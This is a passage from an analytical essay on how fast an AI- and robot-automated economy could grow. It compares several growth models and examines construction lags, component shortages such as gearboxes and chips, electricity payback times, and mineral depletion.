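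That is a long-run rate, and land would slow early growth much less. With fixed technology and a 5 percent share for land, each doubling of capital lowers the growth rate before depreciation by about 3 percent of its value. After ten doublings, a rate that started at 0.59 would still be about 0.42. This assumes that extra capital can partly make up for scarce land. If each unit of output required a fixed amount of some limited resource, growth would eventually stop.

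### Whether extra workers can replace machines

The four approaches make different assumptions about saving, technology and how easily one input can replace another. The fourth, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), also holds technology fixed. It uses the same brain estimate as Binder to calculate that an AI able to do one person's work would cost about $15,000. At that cost, growth reaches 30 percent a year if the economy saves about 20 percent of its output, similar to past saving rates in Western countries.

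| Model | Reinvestment | Technology | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, all costs included | All output | Fixed | 0.59 to 0.95 | 9 to 14 months |
| Hanson | Enough to keep interest rates steady | Computer prices halve every two years | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Trammell and Korinek, with land | Constant share | Improves by 1% a year (example) | 0.20 | 3.5 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 20% of output | Fixed | 0.30 | 2.3 years |

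Erdil and Besiroglu's growth rate is low only because the economy in their model saves so little. Growth rises in proportion to saving, so full reinvestment would give a growth rate of about 1.5 per year before depreciation, almost twice that of Binder's economy with free labour at emergency hours.

The main reason is that their model lets cheap workers make up for missing machines. Making AI workers ten times cheaper in that model raises growth fivefold, because the economy puts many more workers in each factory. In Binder's model, making AI workers free raises growth by only about 8 percent, because every extra dollar of output still needs its full set of machines.

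Real factories probably fall somewhere between Binder's fixed recipes and Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. Extra workers can staff a night shift, and Binder includes this when he lengthens working hours. With robots and computing paid for, growth rises from 0.56 at today's hours to 1.26 around the clock. Once every machine runs all week, more workers can raise output only by using the machines better or by doing some of the work with simpler tools. Binder's fixed recipes exclude both. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula puts no limit on either, so under it a steelworks with enough workers could run with almost no furnaces.

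## How construction delays slow compounding

In the growth equation for many industries, a new furnace starts work the day it is made. A real factory takes months or years to build, and the steel and machinery already on the site produce nothing until it opens. The construction lag is the time between committing resources to new capital and its first output.

A construction delay cuts growth by a larger proportion when the economy is growing faster, while a higher construction cost cuts it by the same proportion at any growth rate. Suppose a workshop takes $1 million of machinery. If a new design needs another $1 million of machinery, each workshop takes twice as much output to build, and the growth rate halves. If the workshop instead has to stand empty for a year while its floor hardens, it needs no extra machinery, and the owner loses only what the $1 million could have earned elsewhere.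 In an economy growing at 0.05 per year, that is about $50,000. In an economy growing at 0.8 per year, the $1 million would have become $2.2 million, so the owner loses $1.2 million, which is more than the price of the workshop.

A construction lag of T years slows growth as much as multiplying the cost of capital goods by e^(gT) would, where g is the annual growth rate. The effect is small at ordinary growth rates, and Millar (2005) notes in *Gestation Lags for Capital, Cash Flows, and Tobin's Q* that investment models typically assume capital becomes productive almost immediately after purchase. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an example in which a two-year lag adds about 10 percent to the cost of capital goods at an interest rate of 5 percent a year. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, the same lag would multiply the cost by about five.

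### One industry with a delay

Suppose each dollar of capital makes A dollars of new capital a year, nothing wears out, and the owners reinvest everything. New capital comes into use T years after the output that went into it is produced.

The capital that starts work today comes from output made T years ago. If the stock grows at the rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−gT), and so was its output. For each dollar of capital in service today, new capital therefore arrives at a rate of A × e^(−gT) dollars a year. That is the growth rate:

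g = A e^(−gT)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes the stock of T years ago smaller compared with today's. Multiplying both sides by T e^(gT) gives gT × e^(gT) = AT. Mathematicians solve equations of this form with the Lambert W function. W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by e raised to that same number. So gT = W(AT), and

g = W(AT) / T.

If A is 1 per year and the lag is one year, the growth rate is W(1) = 0.567, because 0.567 × e^0.567 = 1. The stock doubles in 0.693/0.567 = 1.22 years.

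| Construction lag | Growth rate if A = 1 | Doubling time if A = 1 | Doubling time if A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.69 years | 0.35 years |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 0.99 years | 0.61 years |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.22 years | 0.81 years |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 1.63 years | 1.15 years |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 1.98 years | 1.45 years |

The first year of construction delay adds about six months to the doubling time, and the third adds only four. With a three-year delay, the robot population still doubles in just under two years.

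The slowdown comes entirely from unfinished capital. With a one-year lag and A equal to 1, the economy has 76 cents in unfinished projects for every dollar of capital in service. Only 57 percent of its capital is in service, so it grows at 57 percent of the rate it would reach without the lag. For any values of A and T, the growth rate is A multiplied by the share of capital in service.

A lag also reduces the benefit of better machines. With no lag, doubling A halves the doubling time. With a one-year lag, doubling A shortens the doubling time only from 1.22 years to 0.81, because a year's delay slows a faster-growing economy more. Halving the lag without changing A shortens it to 0.99 years. Doing both shortens it to 0.61 years, half the original, because everything then happens twice as fast.

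When capital is very productive, the construction lag is the main limit on growth. If productivity, A, rose a hundredfold with the lag still at one year, the doubling time would fall only sixfold, to two and a half months. The same limit would apply to an energy source that generates as much energy within weeks as it took to build.

### Robots that wear out

Population biologists use a more general version of this equation, named after the mathematician Leonhard Euler and the demographer Alfred Lotka. The Euler–Lotka equation gives the growth rate of a population whose members give birth and die at known ages:

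1 = ∫ e^(−ga) l(a) m(a) da

Here l(a) is the share of newborn females that survive to age a, and m(a) is the number of daughters a female of that age has per year. The factor e^(−ga) is needed because, in a growing population, older females were born in years with fewer births. The growth rate is the value of g that makes the sum over all ages equal 1.

For robots, age runs from the day their makers commit the materials. A robot produces nothing until age T. It then makes A robots a year until it wears out N years later. The equation becomes

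g = A e^(−gT) (1 − e^(−gN)),

which is the earlier formula with an extra term for wear. If A is 1 and the lag is one year, robots that last ten years double in 1.22 years, the same to two decimal places as robots that last forever. With a working life of five years, the doubling time is 1.28 years. It is 1.47 years if they last three years and 1.94 if they last two. Robots that last only one year each make one replacement and then stop, so their number never grows.

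If each robot lasts five years, retirements slow a fast-growing fleet only a little, because few of its robots are old. If a fifth of all robots failed every year regardless of age, they would also last five years on average, but the fleet would take longer to double, at 1.57 years. Models that subtract a fixed depreciation rate therefore understate growth if most machines run well for a set number of years and then fail.

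### A mine that takes three years to build

An economy can double every year even if its mines take three years to build. The same is possible in a fish population. If each female breeds once, at age three, and leaves 20 surviving daughters, the population grows 20-fold every three years. It therefore doubles about every eight months, even though each female takes three years to breed.

Tom Davidson, one of the two researchers behind the five-month payback estimate, responded to a reader's objection that mines are slow to open. The reader said a new mine typically needs more than a decade of exploration and study, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and starting production. Davidson replied that even if every mine took at least three years to build, the robots could double every year by enlarging the mines eightfold in each three-year cycle. This would require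 a larger share of their labour, which he thought feasible because mines cost much less than other industrial capital.

The small economy of workshops, power plants and fuel mines can show how large that share would be. Without delays, it grew at a rate of 1.0 per year and doubled in 8.3 months, and mines received 10 percent of new machinery. Suppose that mines now take three years to open and need all their machinery on the first day. If g is the growth rate, each unit of machinery for mines now counts e^(3g) times, so the growth equation is

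1 = g (0.9 + 0.1 e^(3g)).

The solution is g = 0.64, a doubling time of 13 months, so the economy doubles nearly three times while one mine is under construction. But mines receive 43 percent of all new machinery instead of 10 percent. If the machinery arrives evenly over the three years of construction, mines receive 30 percent and the economy doubles in 11 months.

In Binder's figures for the US economy, with factories running day and night and no other delays, growth falls from 0.79 a year to 0.70 if mines and wells need twice as much capital, and to 0.50 if they need five times as much. A three-year construction time with even spending acts like a threefold increase in that capital, which would put growth at about 0.63 and lengthen the economy's doubling time from 10.5 months to 13.

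Long construction times tie up capital, and they also force investors to build for demand that doesn't exist yet. If a mine takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, miners have to start enough mines today to supply an economy eight times as large, so they need seven mines under construction for every one in operation. If growth then slowed to one doubling every two years, demand after three years would be only 2.8 times today's, and almost two thirds of the mines would be idle. Investors who feared this would build fewer mines, and the shortage of ore would then slow growth. Central planning or long-term contracts could reduce the risk, but someone would still have to bear what remained.

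Davidson's reply is also weaker for exploration than for construction. Searching for ore ties up little capital, so by itself it barely slows steady growth. But if a deposit took more than 14 years to go from first survey to first ore, an economy that doubled every year would be over 16,000 times as large by then. Nobody could plan exploration on that scale, so miners would have to rely on known deposits or explore much faster.

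The arithmetic for slow mines also applies to factories, which weakens Forethought's objection that a five-month doubling would require builders to finish factories within weeks. Even with a five-month doubling, a factory could take a full year to build if the owners started enough of them in advance. With spending spread evenly over that year, each factory would in effect cost 2.6 times as much. The cost of the factories would still make a five-month doubling hard to reach.

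### How long factories take to build

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is the usual example of fast construction. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives its construction time as 168 days. Denain and Rivière's report for the research institute Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), gives eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. The two figures would agree if the 168 days were working days.

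Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money and demand, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. Similar projects take two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant is faster there. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to switch a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. These figures include the time to construct the building, install and test the machines, work out the production process and train staff. They all assume human builders and managers.

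Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that AI data centres typically take one to two years to build, though xAI's Colossus supercomputer took 122 days. The largest sites take one to three years. Their builders divide them into phases with several buildings, which they can partly construct in parallel.

Binder expects robot crews working around the clock to finish factories in three to six months, which would match or beat the fastest Chinese projects. That speed is plausible for a crew that never stops, but no construction industry has ever averaged it.

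The growth equation should use a lag of only about half the construction time, because a builder commits materials gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, the money spent on foundations is tied up for six months before it helps to produce anything, while the money spent on the last machines is tied up for a few days. If spending is even, the average is three months. The average is shorter if the expensive machinery is installed at the end, and any testing after the last machine arrives adds its full length to the lag.

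Halving the construction lag, as if all spending happened at the midpoint, works well for short projects but underestimates the cost of long ones. Compared with spending at the midpoint, paying for foundations early adds more to the effective cost than buying machines late saves, and this difference grows with the length of the project. For a six-month factory in an economy growing at 0.8 per year, halving the lag raises the effective cost by 22 percent, while the exact increase is 23 percent. For a three-year mine in an economy that doubles every year, halving multiplies the effective cost by 2.8, while the exact factor is 3.4.

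### The US supply chain with delays

To include lags in the equation for many industries, Binder multiplies the capital requirements for each good by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate and T is the lag for that good. The lag is the same for every buyer, since a factory building takes as long to build for a chemical company as for a toolmaker. Because the capital requirements now also depend on the growth rate, the computer starts with a trial rate, solves the equation for a new one, and repeats until the rate stops changing.

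The table shows yearly growth rates after paying for robots and computing, assuming factories run day and night. It leaves out higher mining costs. The lags are averages, so a one-year lag for buildings corresponds to about two years of construction.

| Equipment lag | No building lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
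| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Even in the slowest case, where factories take about four years to build and equipment takes six months to become useful, the doubling time is 18 months. With typical Western construction times and a five-week equipment lag, it is 14 months. Binder says in his August 2026 article that with delays included the economy "still doubles in well under two years". Every case in the table supports this, as long as the owners reinvest everything.

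Equipment delays slow growth about as much as building delays do, because equipment and buildings each make up roughly half the value of capital. A six-month delay lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.64 if it affects only equipment, and to 0.68 if it affects only buildings. Fast construction would therefore achieve little if specialised machines, some of which now take more than a year to arrive, were still delivered slowly.

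The one-industry formula nearly matches Binder's growth rates. With A set to 0.79 and a six-month lag on everything, it gives 0.59, compared with Binder's 0.58. With a three-month lag, it gives 0.67, compared with Binder's 0.66. So the effect of a delay depends mostly on the average lag per dollar of capital, and very little on the details of the 400 industries.

Binder's all-cost rates of 0.59 and 0.95 are based on an average lag of six months for buildings, which means that a factory takes about a year to build. That is normal in China now, so the rates depend on the rest of the world matching China's construction speed, but not on robots building faster than people.

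Binder later replaced the two lags with separate ones for each industry. He included shipping time, production time, such as the 90 days an advanced chip spends in the plant, and the months that chip plants, refineries and smelters need after construction before they run properly. He then removed all permitting time and cut the other delays to the shortest anyone has demonstrated, except where physics sets a minimum, as with hardening concrete. Growth came to 0.68, a doubling time of 12 months. The closest entry in the table, with six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment, is 0.66. The more detailed calculation therefore supports the simple one, though both use the same data on capital.

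Chipmaking is the obvious candidate for an industry slow enough to hold back the rest. Commenting online as djbinder, Binder argued that an economy can compensate for longer lead times by producing more in the slow sector, as Davidson argues about mines. Binder was describing an economy that has already adapted to fast growth, and he acknowledged he had not studied semiconductors in detail.

The delivery times suppliers quote today can be much longer than these lags, because they include time spent in a queue. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers may wait years for one because manufacturers have more orders than they can fill. Binder counts only the three months. That is right for steady growth, in which transformer factories expand along with everything else, but today's queues would postpone the first doubling.

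## Which steps in the supply chain hold growth back

Transformer makers can end a shortage by building more factories. If robots needed something their own factories couldn't make, a shortage of it would last. Both kinds of shortage delay deliveries, but only the second would keep limiting how fast the robot population grows.

A step that needs a lot of machinery lowers the growth rate by a fixed amount. When the power plants in the two-industry example needed twice as much machinery, growth fell from 1.11 to 0.77 per year and stayed there, because the economy could still build as many power plants as it needed. An input supplied from outside the economy has no effect on growth at first, but once robot makers use all of it, robot production can grow only as fast as its supply.

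### Closure and outside parts

A self-reproducing industrial system's closure is the fraction of its own parts and materials that it can make. If NASA's 100-ton lunar factory can make 95 tons of each yearly copy from lunar soil, and Earth must send the other five, mostly chips and precision bearings, the factory's closure is 95 percent by weight.

The first copy needs a five-ton delivery. If rockets can carry up to 100 tons a year, the factories can double five times, from one to 32. The next doubling would take 160 tons, so from then on the Moon gains only 20 factories a year. Raising closure to 99 percent cuts each delivery to one ton, which allows two more doublings. But the last few percent tend to be the hardest to make. One participant in an online discussion of self-copying machine shops guessed that a shop would need about five years to reproduce everything in it except electronics,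 high-speed steel, diamond powder and perhaps bearings.

Human industry as a whole has much higher closure than a lunar factory, since it already makes all of these things, though it can't make ore, oil, land or people. A single robot company has much lower closure, because it buys parts from industries that may be growing much more slowly.

Suppose that robot production doubles every year, and that each robot needs a part whose supply doubles only every two years. Robot makers use 1 percent of that supply at first. Every two years, they need four times as many parts while the supply doubles, so their share of it doubles. The share reaches 100 percent after 6.6 doublings, or 13.3 years. By then robot production has grown 10,000-fold and the supply of the part 100-fold. After that, robot production can double only every two years.

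In general, if robots start with a share s of the supply, robot production doubles every T years and the part's supply doubles every P years, the part becomes the limit after

log₂(1/s) / (1/T − 1/P) years.

| Starting share of the supply | Doubling time of the supply | Years until the part limits robots | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 years | 19.9 | 2 years |
| 1% | 2 years | 13.3 | 2 years |
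| 10% | 2 years | 6.6 | 2 years |
| 1% | 10 years | 7.4 | 10 years |
| 1% | Never doubles | 6.6 | Production stops growing |

The outside part always limits growth eventually, but this can take a long time. Suppose a second economy has no outside parts but includes an expensive step, so it doubles every 16 months instead of every 12. After 13.3 years, it has grown only 1,000-fold, while the economy in the second row, which uses an outside part, has grown 10,000-fold. The second economy doesn't catch up until both have grown a millionfold, after nearly 27 years. For predicting the robot population in ten years, expensive steps therefore matter more than outside parts, unless robots already use a large share of some outside input.

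### How an economy gets round a shortage

The example assumes that robot makers can outbid every other buyer. This is often reasonable if the part is cheap. If the price of a $300 part in a $30,000 robot rises tenfold, the robot costs 9 percent more, while other buyers may stop buying the part. If other buyers keep half the supply, robots reach the limit after 11.3 years instead of 13.3.

Engineers can also delay the limit by redesigning the robot to use less of the part. Halving the amount in each robot delays the limit by two years. If engineers could halve the amount again every two years, the part would never limit growth.

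A high price also makes people look for substitutes. Aluminium conducts 61 percent as well as copper for the same cross-section, but is a third as dense. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, and weighs half as much. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 30 percent larger, which most factories could tolerate. Other substitutes are much worse. Ferrite magnets, which don't need rare-earth metals, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as the best rare-earth magnets.

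Some tasks can't replace each other at all. For example, a factory can't make up for missing bearings with extra paint. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls tasks that limit total output in this way "weak links". How tight the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Every task is a weak link when the elasticity is below one, and at zero the tasks must be done in fixed proportions.

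The table shows how much total output grows if 99 percent of tasks expand enormously and the other 1 percent don't expand at all.

| Elasticity of substitution | Other tasks grow 1,000-fold | Other tasks grow 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | No growth | No growth |
| 0.5 | 91-fold | 100-fold |
| 1 | 933-fold | 871,000-fold |
| 2 | 981-fold | 980,000-fold |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the remaining 1 percent of tasks limit growth to 100-fold, however productive everything else becomes. That still allows 6.6 doublings.

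Jones and Tonetti use this kind of model to project the effects of gradual automation in the United States. Growth speeds up so slowly in their projection that output is only 4 percent higher in 2040, and 19 percent higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. They warn that the numbers are very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines have taken over so far.

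The projection is evidence about how long full automation might take, but offers little evidence about growth afterwards. Output over the next 75 years is much the same in a version of the model where machines eventually do everything and growth becomes explosive as in one where people keep a few tasks forever and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. Binder's calculation makes a stricter assumption about substitution, since his fixed recipes have an elasticity of zero between inputs. His economy still doubles in about a year because every input can expand, whereas weak links hold growth back when an essential input can't.

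### Gearboxes

High-precision reducers are the humanoid robot parts closest to running out. A reducer is a gearbox between a motor and a joint. Motors spin fast but with little force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers.

Denain and Rivière compared the world's current output of each component with the number that a fairly simple humanoid needs. For example, the world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year and each humanoid needs six, which sets a ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year. The last column of the table compares each component's ceiling with their estimate of 16,000 humanoids made in 2025.

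| Component | Humanoids per year that current supply allows | Doublings above 2025 output |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary gearboxes | 500,000 | 5.0 |
| Cycloidal gearboxes | 500,000 | 5.0 |
| Strain wave gearboxes | 1,000,000 | 6.0 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 6.3 |
| High-resolution position sensors | 1,250,000 | 6.3 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 6.6 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7.9 |
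| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 8.1 |

These ceilings assume that robot makers get the whole supply, leaving none for machine tools or other uses. But manufacturers publish little about their output, so Denain and Rivière think the figures for the components below the gearboxes are probably too low. Cameras, batteries, wiring and ordinary bearings aren't close to limiting production. For example, a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the world's cameras.

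If the number of humanoids made per year kept doubling every six months, as it has recently, it would reach the limit set by gearbox supply after two and a half years. Removing that limit alone would let production double only 1.3 more times before the supply of torque and position sensors limited it, so robot makers need many suppliers to expand at once.

Gearbox suppliers can probably increase output quickly. They work to tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres of chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. If demand for robots suddenly surged, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. If that increase took the three years they allow, output would double every 7 to 11 months with human engineers and workers running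 the factories.

Better hands could make a gearbox shortage worse. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most manufacturers copied that design, each robot could need at least three times as many gearboxes. Existing factories may also be unable to make enough of the tiny gearboxes that fingers need. But warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and good software has sometimes let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

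Gearboxes therefore look like a limit on robot production for the next few years. But ordinary machine tools can make them from ordinary steel, so there is no apparent reason a fully automated economy couldn't make as many as it needed.

### Chips

Chips are harder to judge. Under Binder's first essay, a reader suggested that the supply of the most advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doubling it every year with current technology might be difficult. Besides his point about lead times, Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even if they turn out to be expensive. The reply to Binder was that the answer depends on whether a huge increase in spending can expand such a complex industry so quickly. Perhaps chips would become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling, if not the first.

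Binder and the reader who raised the problem disagree less than it seems. The reader thought chips were unlikely to prevent fast growth overall, and Binder said he might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry.

A rough calculation from Binder's own costs supports Binder's claim that chips hardly matter, provided that cost and delay are the only problems with them. Robots and computing together account for about 9 cents of the $1.27 of capital needed for an extra dollar of yearly output. Suppose half of this is computing, and that chip plants are so slow to build that computing effectively costs 3.4 times as much, the same multiple as for a mine that takes three years to build in an economy that doubles every year. The total then rises to $1.38, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.73 per year, and the doubling time increases from 10.5 months to 11.5.

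The robots themselves wouldn't need many chips either. Binder's central estimate is that a server with eight AI chips can run about 30 robots around the clock. The 500,000 humanoids that current gearbox supply allows would then need about 17,000 servers. If matching a human brain took a hundred times as much computing as that estimate assumes, they would need 1.7 million servers, and chips could well run out before gearboxes.

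The stronger argument on the other side is that chipmaking depends on unwritten knowledge. In a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*), the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left only the machines and the textbooks, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, since that would be very profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee says he doesn't know the industry well, and neither of them has data. If Lee is right, skilled people are an outside input to chipmaking until AI has learned what they know.

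Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, also find that skilled people are the limit. They think a large expansion of production is plausible, but conclude that all the AI chips made by 2034 are unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ calculations in total. This limit constrains plans for developing very powerful AI but hardly affects running robots. At Binder's central estimate, a billion robots working around the clock for a year would use about 3 × 10³¹ calculations, or one part in 30,000 of that total.

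*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that even if AI did all the engineering and planning, chipmakers would still wait 12 to 18 months for ASML's chip-printing machines, because ASML depends on specialised suppliers with limits of their own. But this argument explicitly assumes that there are no humanoid robots, so it applies to the years before a robot population starts to compound, when AI can design a chip plant but people still have to build it.

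TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, a newsletter from a semiconductor research firm, reports that AI has pushed chip prices up dramatically, though it says the current chip shortage is only part of the reason for high prices. Adjusted for inflation, the chip market is growing by only 11 percent a year, which would double it in 6.6 years, and spending on chipmaking equipment is growing slowly. Slow growth despite high prices would fit Shulman's view that manufacturers limit expansion because they fear a fall in demand, although TechInsights doesn't offer that explanation.

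The supply of AI chips is growing much faster than the market as a whole. According to a Stanford course page that credits Epoch AI, the total computing power of newly made chips grows 45 percent a year, doubling every 22 months. Part of that increase comes from better chips, so the number of chips grows more slowly. The page also notes that usable computing is limited by whichever input is in shortest supply, and that as chip supply expands, the shortage may move to memory, electricity or the connections between chips.

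*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* notes that chipmakers have used better chips to make better chips for decades. Their industry outgrew the world economy, but its growth never exploded. This is a good reason not to assume that any industry which improves its own tools must grow explosively. It doesn't rule out a steady doubling every year or two, which only requires putting output back into capacity. The comparison is also limited because human engineers and technicians did much of the work throughout those decades.

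### Electricity

Electricity is more likely than chips to be the main bottleneck, the step whose improvement would speed up the whole economy most. To find the tightest constraints, Binder calculated each industry's payback time, which is how long its plant takes to make as much of its product as rebuilding the plant uses, including what all the suppliers use.

In the two-industry example, a power plant that makes one unit of electricity a year contains two units of machinery, which took 0.4 units of electricity to make. The plant generates that much electricity in 0.4 years, so the electricity supply couldn't grow faster than 1/0.4 = 2.5 per year, even if making machinery required no other inputs. The whole economy grew at only 1.11 per year because workshops need machinery too.

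The table gives some of Binder's results for the United States. The first column of figures is for today's energy mix. In the second, electricity replaces fossil fuels throughout the economy and comes from ordinary large solar farms.

| Industry | Payback time, current energy | Payback time, solar |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
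| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 per year** | **0.48 per year** |
| **Doubling time of the whole economy** | **7 months** | **17 months** |

The rate of 1.15 is higher than the earlier 0.79 for the same working hours because Binder left out capital that exists only for human workers. Neither column includes construction delays.

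Solar power has a much longer energy payback time than gas, meaning it takes longer to generate as much electricity as was used to build it. This is partly because a gas power station takes little electricity to build. Fuel supplies most of the energy for making its steel and concrete, and the fuel it burns later comes out of the ground. In the solar economy, electricity has to supply all the energy for making materials. Estimates that add up the energy used to make each component of a panel also give payback times of around a year, so the result doesn't depend only on Binder's economic tables.

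If energy were free, growth in the economy with today's energy mix would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, shortening the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then be the tightest constraints.

Binder's first essay reached a similar conclusion by a different method, using government projections of the cost of each kind of power plant. With capital for human workers included, the economy grows at 0.79 per year on fossil fuels. With 2030 costs, it grows at 0.68 on solar panels alone, 0.50 on nuclear power and 0.45 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. The figure for solar panels alone is too high for an economy whose factories run at night. A reader objected that four hours of storage is also far too little, and Binder agreed. More batteries would lower the growth rate further, unless factories that use a lot of power could shut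 down at night.

Even so, the economy can build more power plants, so electricity slows growth in the same way as any other step that takes a lot of resources. All of these figures also assume that engineers keep using solar panels designed to last for decades, but a fast-growing economy might prefer panels that are quicker to make.

### Robots and solar panels that make each other

Most economic models of robots ignore the fact that robots run on energy. Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, includes it. He considers an economy in which robots use energy to make solar panels, and also use energy to make more robots. The two stocks change as follows:

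- New panels per year = A × (robots making panels)^k × (energy for making panels)^(1−k), minus the panels that wear out.
- New robots per year = C × (robots making robots)^m × (energy for making robots)^(1−m), minus the robots that wear out.

A and C measure how productive each process is. The exponents k and m, which lie between zero and one, measure how much each process depends on robots rather than energy. Each panel produces a fixed amount of energy Q per year.

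On a steady path, robots and energy have to grow at the same rate. If robots grew more slowly than energy, there would be fewer and fewer robots per unit of energy, and panel-making would slow down until energy no longer outgrew robots. Likewise, if energy grew more slowly than robots, robot-making would slow down until robots no longer outgrew energy.

For a simple case, suppose A and C are both 1, k and m are both one half, a tenth of all robots and panels wear out each year, and all the energy goes into making more of both. Growth is fastest when each process gets half the robots and half the energy. The growth rate is then √Q/2 − 0.1.

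| Yearly energy per panel (Q) | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 9 months |
| 1 | 0.4 | 21 months |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 4.6 years |
| 0.04 | 0 | No growth |

Lemoine proves that, in the general model, robots and panels can't replace themselves below a certain level of productivity, and that this threshold is lower when robots are easier to make or last longer. Above it, growth continues without any new technology. When people, rather than robots, make the panels, growth can last without new technology only if energy can largely replace workers and machinery in panel production.

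In his model, though, people still make the final goods, so consumers benefit much more slowly than the robots and panels multiply. Output per person grows at E/(E + L) times the growth rate of energy per person, where E and L are the shares of final output that pay for energy and labour. If those shares are 5 and 60 percent and energy per person doubles every year, output per person takes 13 years to double.

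Lemoine hasn't finished the part of the paper that puts real numbers into the model, so the paper gives no doubling time for today's panels. It also assumes land for panels is plentiful, which is reasonable for early doublings but can't remain true forever.

### Minerals

Copper ore has to be mined, and as miners use up the best deposits, they must dig up and crush more rock for each ton of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more mining capital each ton would take in a larger economy with current methods, as shown in the table.

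| Metal | Economy twice as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Aluminium | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Lithium | 1.0× | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Cobalt | 1.7× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Dysprosium (a rare earth) | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× |
| Iridium | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× |

Copper is probably the most important of these. Miners worked ore with about 2 percent copper in 1900, and today the average is about 0.5 percent. In Chile, the copper content of ore fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, and copper mines used 46 percent more energy. Because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, doubling the world's capital means mining about as much again as in all of history. Binder estimates that the worst ore in use would then contain 0.37 percent copper. In an economy ten times as large, it would contain 0.15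 percent, so each ton of copper would require mining over three times as much rock as today.

Copper mining may hit a barrier when ore grades fall to around 0.1 percent. Above that grade, copper forms separate mineral grains that miners can sort from crushed rock. Below it, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy that doubles every year grows tenfold in 3.3 years, so it might reach this barrier only a few years after fast growth begins.

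But the effect on growth is small, because copper mines are a tiny part of all capital. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much capital, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 per year. Beyond the barrier, this estimate no longer applies, and aluminium would have to replace copper in most uses. Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so it won't run out, although smelting it takes a lot of electricity. Iron, which matters most to a growing economy, is also plentiful.

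Rare metals with no good substitute are a more serious concern than one would expect from the averages. Dysprosium keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so getting enough would mean mining and processing 50 to 100 times its weight in unneeded metals, which is expensive but possible. One reader of Binder's essay worried about gold, which electronics makers use in small amounts, and calculated that extracting as much gold and silver from common rock as miners now produce would cost more than the economy's entire output. Manufacturers would use much less of these metals long before costs rose that high.

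In a Forethought interview, Binder argues that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier. The evidence supports him for the first few doublings but is weaker after that, because his estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size. An economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times today's size after ten years.

### Oil

Oil would run short much sooner than metals, because the economy burns most of it. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far and can probably recover another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that making today's buildings and machines took about 500 billion barrels.

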